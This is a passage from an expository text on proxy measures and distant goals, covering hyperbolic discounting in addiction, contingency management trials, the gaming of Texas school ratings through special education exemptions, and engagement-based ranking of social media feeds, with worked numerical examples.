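| Days until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic: 50 sooner | Hyperbolic: 100 later | Exponential: 50 sooner | Exponential: 100 later |
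|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 17.4 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 | 29.5 | 43.0 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.5 | 59.0 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 45 | 65.6 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 72.9 |

Ten days ahead, the hyperbolic discounter prefers to wait for the larger reward of 100. Two days before the smaller reward is due, the two rewards have equal value, because 50/3 = 100/6. After that, the discounter prefers the smaller reward, which seems twice as good as the larger one when it is available immediately.

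Exponential discounting never produces this reversal. If the smaller reward is t days away and the daily discount factor is γ, the person compares 50γᵗ with 100γᵗ⁺³. Dividing the second by the first gives 2γ³, which doesn't depend on t, so a patient person, with γ above about 0.79, always prefers the 100, and an impatient one always prefers the 50. Impatience alone therefore can't explain why someone resolves on Monday not to drink on Friday and then drinks on Friday.

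Before the reversal, the hyperbolic discounter can restrict the later choice, which is called precommitment. Ten days ahead, the person might agree to pay an immediate fine of 30 for taking the smaller reward. When the choice arrives, the 50 is worth only 20 after the fine and the 100 is still worth 25, so the person waits and never pays the fine. An exponential discounter would not need the fine, because their preference would not reverse.

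*Risk factors for harmful alcohol consumption among employees* describes a 2022 trial that comes close to this. Koffarnus and colleagues recruited people with alcohol use disorder who were willing to pay a $75 deposit into an incentive fund. For 21 days, participants took a breathalyser test three times a day. One group earned $1 a day for submitting samples. The other earned $5 for the first day without alcohol, and the daily payment rose by $1 with each sober day after that. If the increases continued for all 21 days, perfect abstinence would have paid $315, so even someone with no self-control problem could have seen the deposit as a good investment.

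*Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie's (2024) commentary on John and colleagues' article, adds a second mechanism that can produce temporary preferences. A drug or a strong emotion can briefly make a reward more powerful, and people only partly foresee how much they will want something once the appetite arises. A person who underestimates the craving will therefore set a precommitment fine too low. If the reward of 50 feels like 80 on the day, it is still worth 50 after a fine of 30, and the person takes it.

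### Paying for drug-free tests

Treatment programmes can also use immediate rewards to serve a distant goal. In contingency management, patients receive tangible rewards, such as shopping vouchers, for evidence that they have met a target (Psychiatric News, 2021). The evidence is usually a drug-free urine sample.

The table shows why the timing of the voucher matters. When the 50 is available immediately, waiting for the 100 is worth 25. If the person also gets a voucher for 30 on the spot for turning down the 50, waiting is worth 55, so they wait. If the voucher comes three days later, it is worth only 7.5, which makes waiting worth 32.5, so they take the 50. Similarly, delaying access to another rat's company made rats less likely to choose it over a drug.

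*Contingency Management for Drug Use Disorders* reviews five meta-analyses, covering 84 studies and about 11,000 participants. It rates three of the meta-analyses as low or critically low in quality and bases its estimates on the other two. At the end of treatment, the effect on abstinence was d = 0.54, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. At follow-up, it was 0.08, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.16.

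Other reviewers sound more hopeful about the long run. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement*, published in 2026, cites a meta-analysis in which patients were more likely to be abstinent a year after contingency management than after other treatments. *Contingency Management Incentives Increase Recovery Rates*, a page on the treatment website Recovered, gives an odds ratio of 1.22 for drug-free tests up to a year after the incentives end. The page wrongly presents this 22% increase in the odds of a drug-free test as a 22% increase in the probability.

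The two verdicts turn out to be very close. The usual conversion makes an odds ratio of 1.22 equal to a d of about 0.11, hardly different from 0.08. Suppose that 30% of patients in a comparison group are abstinent:

| Result | Abstinent without incentives | Abstinent with incentives |
|---|---|---|
| End of treatment (d = 0.54) | 30% | about 53% |
| Follow-up (d = 0.08) | 30% | about 33% |
| Up to a year later (odds ratio 1.22) | 30% | about 34% |

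The payments make a considerable difference while they continue, but most of that difference disappears when they stop. Keeping a few extra people in every hundred off drugs may still be worth the money.

Longer payment schedules fit this pattern. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes a trial by Kirby and colleagues that compared 12 and 36 weeks of incentives for people with cocaine use disorder who were taking methadone. Those on the longer schedule gave more cocaine-free samples in weeks 24 to 36, well after the other group's incentives had ended. In another trial, 12 weeks of incentives still had a positive effect over 18 months of follow-up, and patients who also received cognitive behavioural therapy did best.

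Smoking may be an exception. *Vaping cessation interventions* cites a review by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, which covered 33 studies with 21,600 participants and found high-certainty evidence that incentives improve quit rates at long-term follow-up. Individual trials have been less encouraging. One published in 2024, with 320 smokers on low incomes, found no significant difference at 26 weeks. *Feasibility and acceptability of strategies aiming to increase smoking cessation rates* describes another, which gave incentives to homeless smokers. They abstained for longer than the comparison group, but the two groups were about equal six months after the programme. With 70 participants, that trial could easily have missed a modest lasting effect.

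A drug-free test is a proxy for recovery. *The effectiveness of psychological interventions delivered by health professionals*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that contingency management had no significant advantage over other active treatments in reducing the problems that cannabis causes in people's lives, either at the end of treatment or up to 11 months later. This evidence of failure is limited because the comparison groups were also getting help, three of the six studies had a high risk of bias, and each follow-up estimate came from only two comparisons. But it is a reason not to assume that a higher rate of drug-free tests means an equal improvement in patients' lives.

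The most direct evidence about the distant goal concerns survival. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites a recent study in which people with stimulant use disorder who received contingency management were less likely to die over the following year than those who did not. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the treatment would have improved survival, which patients could not achieve by gaming a urine test.

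Testing urine is expensive and inconvenient, so some programmes pay for attendance instead. In one trial of people with cocaine use disorder, paying $10 per session almost doubled attendance. But attendance is further from the goal than a negative urine test, since a patient can attend every week and keep using. *Effectiveness and safety of psychosocial interventions*, a 2025 meta-analysis of treatments for cannabis use disorder, compared the two kinds of payment when added to the same therapy. It found some evidence, from only a few studies, that paying for abstinence led to more abstinence than paying for attendance, and that the advantage lasted up to six months after treatment and possibly longer.

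### Which choices reveal a person's goals?

All this assumes that the patient's real goal is to stop, which Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction challenges. Consumers in their model know that using a drug now will make them want it more later, and they weigh this against everything else they care about. They discount exponentially, so they have no reason to abandon their plans unless circumstances change. If such people take heroin, paying them to abstain is a bribe to act against their own preferences.

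Addicts respond to incentives, as the theory requires. Levy points out that they plan carefully, sometimes with great ingenuity, to get money for drugs, and that most eventually quit for ordinary reasons once they have rewarding enough alternatives. Foddy and Savulescu concluded from such evidence that addicts simply have unusual preferences. The soldiers who gave up heroin when it became expensive and shameful fit this view.

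But a hyperbolic discounter would also respond to prices and vouchers, so this evidence doesn't support one theory over the other. Better evidence comes from people who pay to restrict their own choices, or who go to great trouble to avoid drugs that they later go to great trouble to find. Levy argues that if the effort to find drugs shows that people judge them worth taking, the effort to avoid them shows that they judge the opposite. A person's choices then reveal two conflicting preferences, and something other than choice has to determine which one is the goal.

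Ainslie argues that a goal is whatever survives temporary preferences. A drug "hijacks" a person's behaviour if the preference for it doesn't last. If the preference were stable, he writes, only an eventual loss of evolutionary fitness would distinguish the drug from a normal goal. He does not think fitness can replace stability as the standard, because evolution is too slow to keep people's rewards up to date, and people may reasonably want things that reduce their fitness, such as birth control, which makes many lives better but leads to fewer children.

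The Parkinson's patients support Ainslie's standard. Some of them started gambling when they took their medication and stopped when they came off it. It is more natural to say that their goals stayed the same throughout than that the pills temporarily gave them a new one, which would follow if choices always revealed goals. His standard is less convincing for someone who wants heroin every day for twenty years and never wavers, because it implies that nothing has gone wrong with that person's goals, however badly their life goes.

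Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, objects to economists who treat the sale of highly addictive products as a legitimate response to what consumers want. In his view, an organism's implicit goal is survival and health, and policy should reward goals such as well-being directly instead of proxies that are easy to exploit. This view implies that something has gone wrong even for a contented heroin user, but it requires deciding for people what their lives are for. A clinic also has no way to pay for well-being directly, whereas it can pay for a clean urine sample.

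Levy places the conflict in the addict's judgement. He thinks that during the hours addicts spend getting a drug, they sincerely believe that taking it is the best option. The common view is that they know they should abstain but are overcome by an irresistible desire. Levy doubts that a desire could make someone act against their judgement for a whole afternoon of finding money, calling a dealer, driving across town and looking for a private place.

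In his explanation, a cue such as an old street corner produces a large prediction error. The error attracts attention, and the brain tries to eliminate it by acting or by revising its picture of the world. The addict already has a picture that would remove the error, left over from the early days when drugs were mostly fun, and adopts it. Once the drug wears off or the cue is gone, that picture no longer fits, the harms become obvious, and the addict goes back to believing in abstinence. The addict's judgement can switch back and forth like this for as long as the cues keep coming.

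Ainslie and Levy both think that addicts change their minds, but Levy thinks a cue can reverse a preference as effectively as an immediately available reward. Their theories therefore imply somewhat different treatments. Ainslie's theory, hyperbolic discounting, suggests deposits and prompt payments, while Levy's suggests avoiding cues. Levy's theory also predicts that residential treatment will work well until the patient returns to the old neighbourhood, a pattern Levy says is common.

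Levy acknowledges that his mechanism is speculative. He supports it partly with experiments on "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control wears it out. In one, tired participants chose tempting goods even for delivery days later, which suggests that their judgement had changed and not just their resistance to immediate temptation. That evidence looks weaker now than it did in 2014, because a 2016 replication in more than 20 laboratories found almost no depletion effect.

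He also has a reason to trust the sober judgement more. The addict who gives in already knew the drug's attractions and has learned nothing new, and the change of mind comes from a valuation system that the drug has distorted. This test depends on how a preference arose, so it could apply to the heroin user who never wavers, unlike Ainslie's, which depends on how long the preference lasts. But applying it requires knowing that the system is distorted, and researchers still disagree about what dopamine does. A treatment programme needs less theory if patients enrol voluntarily, because the payments then reward something they had already decided to try.

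## Texas schools rated on test scores

Few of the trials in the last section followed patients for much more than a year, but Texas records link pupils' test results to their later college attendance and earnings. Researchers can therefore compare a proxy with something much closer to the goal. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) does this for the school ratings of the 1990s.

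In 1993, Texas began rating each school Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary. A high school's rating depended mainly on how many of its tenth-graders (aged about 15 or 16) passed state exams in reading, writing and maths. Attendance and dropout rates also counted. The state calculated each figure for the whole school and for its white, African American, Hispanic and poor pupils, ignoring any group that made up less than 10% of the school. The lowest result set the rating, and in over 90% of cases it was a maths score.

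To be rated Acceptable in 1995, a school needed a pass rate of at least 25%. The threshold rose by five points a year, reaching 50% in 2000. A Recognized rating required at least 70% in 1995 and 80% from 1998.

Local newspapers printed the ratings across full pages. A Low-Performing school had to undergo an evaluation, after which the state could dismiss its leaders or close it. The state rarely did either, but principals believed their jobs depended on the rating. Highly rated schools could win a cash bonus, though only up to $5,000.

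Pupils in special education, which provides extra support for pupils with disabilities, could take the exams, but until 1999 their scores did not count towards the pass rate used to rate schools. Unlike other pupils, they also didn't have to pass the exams to graduate.

### Ten hours of teaching

Between 1994 and 2000, the pass rate in tenth-grade maths rose from 57% to 78%. Supporters called this the Texas miracle, but an analysis found that the exams had become easier between 1995 and 1998. *Accountability Texas-Style* (Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond, 2008) examines a large urban district where primary schools disproportionately excluded weak pupils from the state test. Gains on that test did not show up on another test that had no consequences for the schools.

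The psychologist Donald Campbell predicted this kind of trouble in 1976. Campbell's law holds that the more a society bases its decisions on a numerical indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator and distort the activity it tracks. Goodhart's law concerns the first effect, in which the indicator stops being a good measure. In a school, the second effect may matter more, because the distorted activity is a child's education.

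The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the distortion in 1991 with a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between maths that will be on the test and everything else, such as essays and projects. Spending t hours on the tested maths produces √t units of learning, and spending u hours on the rest produces √u, so each extra hour on either adds less than the one before. The teacher values both kinds of learning equally, but the school pays a bonus b for each unit of tested learning. The teacher therefore maximises

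(1 + b)√t + √u, with t + u = 10.

The best split has t = (1 + b)²u.

| Bonus | Hours on tested maths | Hours on the rest | Tested learning | Total learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The bonus raises tested learning but lowers total learning. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary if nobody can measure an important part of the job.

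A bonus can also help. A teacher who cares half as much about the tested maths as about the rest will spend only two of ten hours on it, for a total of 4.24. With a bonus of 0.5, the teacher would spend five hours on each, raising the total to 4.47. Whether a bonus helps therefore depends on whether the things people do to raise the measure a little further also serve the goal.

### The same exam at two thresholds

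Deming and colleagues followed 887,713 pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999. Because the thresholds kept rising, a school could be safe one year and at risk the next without having changed. A school with a predicted maths pass rate of 35% had an even chance of being rated Acceptable in 1997, when the threshold was 35%, but only a small chance in 1998, when it was 40%. The researchers compared pupils who entered a school in safe years with pupils who entered the same school when its rating was in doubt, adjusting for their earlier scores and background.

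Pressure to avoid the lowest rating made the average pupil 0.6 percentage points more likely to attend a four-year college. Pressure to earn the Recognized rating had no significant effect on the average pupil. The effects were much larger for pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade, two years before the exam that counted.

| Effect on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of Low-Performing | School with a chance of Recognized |
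|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
| Newly in special education in tenth grade | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

Only about 10% of these pupils went to a four-year college. At 25 they earned about $14,000 on average, so the changes in earnings were a gain of about 2% and a loss of about 5%. In Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, the same researchers explain that the gains and losses for weak pupils roughly cancelled out across the state because high-scoring schools have fewer weak pupils.

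As a check, the researchers looked at schools that would have been at risk because of one group of pupils if that group had not been slightly too small to count. The effects there were close to zero, which is good evidence that the pressure of the ratings caused the changes. It is less certain which pupils gained, because when the researchers also used year-to-year changes in each school's intake, the benefits at the lower threshold were spread more evenly between weak and strong pupils. The harm at the higher threshold remained, and the fall in weak pupils' college attendance grew to 2.8 points.

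Judged by net improvement, extra pressure succeeded at the lower threshold but failed weak pupils at the higher one. The study can't show whether Texas would have done better without any ratings, because every school in it was already under the rating system.

### Why exemption paid at one threshold

The two kinds of school had different ways to raise their pass rates. The typical school at risk of the lowest rating had 212 pupils in a year group, and 56% had passed eighth-grade maths. The typical school with a chance of being Recognized had 114 pupils in a year group, and 84% had passed.

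Suppose each school is about five percentage points short of its threshold. The smaller one has 86 passes out of 114, or 75%, and needs 80%. It can help 6 more pupils to pass or exempt 7 failing pupils by moving them into special education. The larger one has 95 passes out of 212, or 45%, and needs 50%. It can help 11 more pupils to pass or exempt 22. Exempting a failing pupil raises the pass rate about p times as much as teaching that pupil to pass, where p is the current pass rate. Exemptions therefore work better where most pupils already pass, and a school can more easily justify a handful of them than a few dozen.

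The larger schools mostly had to teach, and Deming and colleagues found some evidence that they added staff, particularly in remedial classes. Their pupils earned more maths credits, including in courses well beyond the level of the exam. Teaching the tested maths seems to have led to more learning here, whereas in the ten-hour example it crowds out other learning. Passing a basic exam on time probably made it easier to go on to algebra and pre-calculus. When the researchers controlled for maths courses, the gains in degrees and earnings almost disappeared, which suggests that the extra maths was the main reason for them.

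At schools with a chance of being rated Recognized, the probability that a weak pupil entered special education more than doubled, from about 2%. These pupils also completed fewer maths courses. Their graduation rate did not fall, and may have risen slightly, because more of them received special education diplomas, which did not require the exam. An official who checked the ratings against graduation rates would have missed the harm.

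Deming and colleagues conclude that exemptions played a large part in the losses in college attendance and earnings, because the losses disappear when they control for special education status in tenth grade. But exemptions are unlikely to have been the whole cause. For every 1,000 weak pupils, 24 more entered special education and 18 fewer went to a four-year college. If reclassification explained all the losses, three-quarters of the reclassified pupils would otherwise have gone to a four-year college, in a group where one in ten normally does. Each would also have lost about $31,000 a year, more than twice what such pupils earn. Either the schools also harmed weak pupils whom they did not reclassify, perhaps by putting them in easier courses, or the estimated losses are too large.

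### Closing the exemption

In 1999, Texas began counting the scores of special education pupils who took the exams. But a committee of parents and school staff could still excuse a pupil from the exams. Education Week (2000) reported a University of Texas analysis in which the schools that rose in the 1999 ratings had the biggest increases in exemptions. Its author called for more research.

In *Included To Be Excluded*, Choi compares schools by their share of special education pupils before the change, since schools with a larger share had more to lose. For every additional 10 percentage points in that share, the proportion of special education pupils taking the exams fell by about 7 points. The schools excused the weakest pupils first. Average scores rose among those still tested, but Choi followed the same pupils over time and found they had not improved.

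Some ninth-graders also left before the tenth-grade exam. For the same 10-point difference, the share of special education pupils who graduated from high school fell by 0.7 points, and the share employed in their late twenties fell by 1.2 points. Choi's paper is unpublished, but it suggests that a rule meant to make schools teach these pupils instead gave schools a reason to exclude them.

Texas banned most of the exemptions in 2001, but introduced an alternative test for special education pupils that did not count towards the ratings. Schools moved weak pupils to that test, and participation in the main exams did not recover.

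By then, the Texas system had become the model for No Child Left Behind, a federal law that required every state to rate its schools. The law let states leave out only the 1% to 3% of pupils with the most severe disabilities. The Texas Tribune reports that in 2003 and 2004 Texas left out 9%, which allowed more than 400 school districts to meet federal standards they would otherwise have missed. Educators told the newspaper they were protecting disabled pupils from an unsuitable exam. Federal officials thought Texas was gaming the system, and in 2005 the state agreed to reduce the number gradually.

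Around the same time, the state began monitoring the share of pupils each district placed in special education, with a target of 8.5% or less. According to Chalkbeat's *Hit hardest by Texas' illegal special education cap* (2019), no scientific evidence supported that figure. Over ten years, the statewide share fell from about 12% to 8.5%. The state agency says it never told schools to deny anyone services.

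Ballis and Heath (2021) found in *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education* that the target reduced educational attainment. They report in Brookings' *Special education* that, in districts under pressure to meet the target, pupils already in special education were 13% more likely to lose their place, 2.7% less likely to finish high school and 3.6% less likely to enrol in college.

The state also limited the over-representation of Black pupils in special education, and this had the opposite effect. In districts under pressure to meet that limit, Black pupils who had been in special education became 2% more likely to finish high school and 4.6% more likely to enrol in college. Ballis and Heath suspect that these districts had placed more Black pupils in special education by mistake. The share of pupils in special education is a poor proxy for whether the right pupils are there. Schools under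 pressure raised it in the 1990s and lowered it after 2005, and some pupils lost out both times. The legislature did not ban the state from tracking the percentage until 2017.

### Weaker stakes and other measures

In their article for Education Next, Deming and colleagues suggest that the federal government stop ranking schools and instead guarantee a minimum standard, much as it does for consumer products. They did not test this proposal. It would remove the incentive to become Recognized, which is where the harm occurred. But a small school just below the minimum could still reach it by exempting a few pupils. Their results point to this risk, since both the reclassification and the harm were greater where fewer pupils had failed earlier exams. Cutting the cash bonus would probably do little, because $5,000 was minor compared with a good rating in the newspaper.

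Texas has also tried paying for outcomes closer to the goal. A law passed in 2019 gives districts a bonus for graduates who meet standards for college or a career, such as enrolling in college with good enough test scores or earning an industry-recognised certificate. Kyung and Uchida (2025), in *Resources or Rewards?*, compared districts with stronger and weaker incentives under the law. A one-standard-deviation increase in the incentive raised the share of final-year pupils with a certificate by 2.3 percentage points, from 11%. It had no significant effect on college enrolment.

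Because the bonus depended on graduates, districts had reason to hold back pupils who were unlikely to qualify. By the third year, the same increase in the incentive had lowered the graduation rate by 0.7 points, from 95%, and more pupils dropped out. Yet final-year pupils as a whole were earning more a year later. Certificates explain at most a tenth of that increase, so the districts must have done something else that helped, or the estimate includes some other influence. The bonus seems to have done some good despite the gaming, although one year is too short to show its effect on pupils' careers.

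Texas schools have so far gamed each new measure, repeatedly by changing which pupils counted. Deming and colleagues avoided this problem in their research by assigning each pupil to the first high school they attended, whatever happened afterwards. A state could rate schools in the same way, so that excusing a pupil from an exam, or letting one drop out, would no longer improve the figures. Schools might then try to keep weak pupils from enrolling, and a single exam would still be unsuitable for some pupils with disabilities. The rule also would not stop teachers from neglecting whatever the exam leaves out.

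### Checking against later outcomes

Earnings and degrees arrive too late to serve as a school's rating. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, makes the general point that a proxy for an ongoing competition can't include long-term outcomes, even when they matter to the goal. A state can still use these outcomes to check whether its ratings reward the right things. Good Reason Houston (2025) describes one such project, which tracks Houston pupils into college and work to learn which parts of their schooling best predict a living wage.

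These checks are slow. The first pupils in Deming and colleagues' study started high school in 1995, and the results appeared in 2016, after Texas had changed its rating system. A second test with no consequences for schools can reveal inflated scores within a year, but it provides little information about pupils who have left.

This kind of check also depends on schools having no reason to manipulate it. If Houston found that taking algebra early predicted higher earnings and then rated schools on early algebra, some schools would enrol pupils who weren't ready or make the course easier, and taking it early could stop predicting higher earnings.

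## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media platform gets feedback within seconds, each time a user likes a post, replies to it or lingers over it, whereas Texas took years to learn how its ratings had affected pupils. The ranking algorithm, which decides what each user sees and in what order, is a simple optimiser that raises this engagement. The distant goal might be for users to be glad, on reflection, of the time they spent, which is harder to observe. Most platforms also make their money from advertising, so they profit from longer visits whether or not users are glad of them.

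### From predictions to a feed

For each post it might show, the algorithm predicts how likely the user is to engage with it in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that Twitter's algorithm of April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, report that X, as Twitter has been called since July 2023, gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

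The table shows scores for three invented posts: a friend's holiday photo, an article about sleep and an angry post about a politician. A like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 2, and each post is scored with two different weights for replies. The last column is the user's average answer when asked whether they want to see posts like this, where yes counts as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1.

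| Post | Like | Share | Reply | Score (reply weight 1) | Score (reply weight 27) | Survey answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.2 |
| Sleep article | 15% | 5% | 1% | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Angry post | 5% | 3% | 6% | 0.17 | 1.73 | −0.4 |

With the higher weight, the angry post scores 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 + 0.06 × 27 = 1.73 and goes from last place to first, although the user's habits haven't changed. Any reply weight above 4.2 puts it first. A ranking by survey answers would put the sleep article first and the angry post last.

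Engagement ranking infers what people want from what they do. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. The survey column contains stated preferences. Addiction also raises the question of which choices reveal a person's goals.

### When longer visits are worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that inferring what users want from what they choose can mislead even a platform that cares only about their happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

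In their model, a user has two systems. System 1 is impulsive, and whenever an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise system 2, which is reflective and looks ahead, decides whether to leave. Hyperbolic discounting is one possible source of such a conflict, but the model doesn't depend on it. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, while it still wants more.
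- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which the authors call its moreishness.

On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes W. This gives

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

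net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user never opens the app. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that could see only the middle column would see steady improvement until the user quit. Engagement peaks at 15 items, when p is about 0.91, and the net benefit there is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement always peaks at zero net benefit when only moreishness changes. A platform that maximises engagement in this way fails the same-optimum standard as badly as it can without losing the user.

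A longer visit can also mean a greater benefit to the user. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.9, the user looks at 10 items and the benefit doubles to 20. If q stays at 0.8 and p rises to about 0.83, the user also looks at 10 items, but the benefit falls to 5.

Posts that keep people scrolling are often enjoyable too. If an item's value rises with moreishness, p, as 3 + p, the benefit climbs from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at about 20 items per visit, where engagement is highest.

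Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly the best policy for users if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When engagement and value to the user conflict, the most engaging content is either more moreish than the best content or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second kind is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

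The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's real goals, much as Ainslie treats a goal as whatever survives temporary preferences. It also assumes that users predict their own behaviour correctly and that using the app today doesn't make them want it more tomorrow.

### An audit of Twitter

People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under almost any ranking, so Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also obtained the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

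The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 62% of the political tweets that the algorithm chose expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The algorithm's choices also left readers feeling worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

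Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. If we take stated preferences as the goal and the chronological feed as the baseline, the algorithm narrowly passes the net-improvement standard overall but fails it for political tweets.

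Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's 20 or so tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The ten highest-rated tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ten Twitter had chosen. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

A feed based on what people say they want could therefore show them less from their political opponents. Twitter's algorithm had shown them more, with 16% of its political tweets coming from the other side, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. The researchers partly fixed the problem by favouring the less hostile tweet whenever a user had rated two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. A real platform would also have far more than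 20 tweets to choose from, and might find more civil posts by opponents.

Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap between engagement and people's values. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to them. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote those that matched less well (−0.15). This tendency was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the algorithm slightly favoured posts that matched Republicans' values.

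Replies may explain part of this. People in both parties liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs. Because replies carry so much weight, arguing with a post may lead the feed to show more posts like it, as with the angry post in the table. Epstein and colleagues did not test whether replies have this effect. Their data on what participants engaged with came from only 149 people, and replies made up less than 7% of engagement.

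Ranking also gives users a reason to write differently. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that the algorithm reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%. Some of those tweets may have had no likes because so few people saw them, but a user who wants readers still has reason to provoke a reaction. The comparison by Milli and colleagues doesn't capture this effect, because both feeds drew on tweets that people had written with the algorithm already in place.

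### How much use is unwanted?

If people use social media more than they want to, they should be willing to limit their use. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 and published in 2022. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group, so using less for a while had weakened the habit.

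Other participants could set daily limits for each app, starting the next day. Although nobody paid them to, 89% set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep these limits on their own use for another three weeks, which suggests a self-control problem.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers had guided people through setting their limits, so offering the tool alone would probably achieve less. The experiment didn't change how any feed was ranked, so it can't show how much of the 31% comes from engagement ranking and how much from having a phone within reach.

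A service can still be worth having if people overuse it. In the worked example, if 31% of a visit were unwanted, the user would look at about 7 items and get a benefit of about 7.8, compared with 10 if none were unwanted. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost users in the United States about $20 billion a year. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, but these leave out non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the overall benefit was negative when they included losses to non-users, since some people stay on a platform mainly to avoid missing out.

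Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use these apps. This makes the model by Kleinberg and colleagues look optimistic, because users in the model quit as soon as a visit stops being worthwhile. Someone who expects to stay for ten minutes and stays for an hour may keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

### Small effects on well-being and polarisation

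Cutting use by more than a third improved well-being only a little. In the paid group, the overall score rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people were less distracted. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant. In the group with limits, the overall score rose by 0.04, which was not significant. People who gave up Facebook for four weeks in an earlier experiment also gained 0.09.

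Allcott and colleagues point out that 0.09 is 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as group training, which is respectable for such a simple change. They measured at most six weeks of reduced use, and their participants were 34 on average, so the results can't show the effects of years of use or the effects on teenagers.

The evidence on polarisation is mixed. In 2023, Guess and colleagues reported that, over periods of up to three months, the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues asked about those feelings immediately after each tweet, and such reactions may fade. Also, an experiment that changes one person's feed leaves everyone else writing for the usual ranking. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large, quick effect on individual users, but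 weak evidence about how ranking has changed political discussion as a whole.

### Changing what the feed rewards

Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many companies already train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay with a platform. Platforms still rank mainly by engagement, partly because they get far fewer survey answers than clicks.

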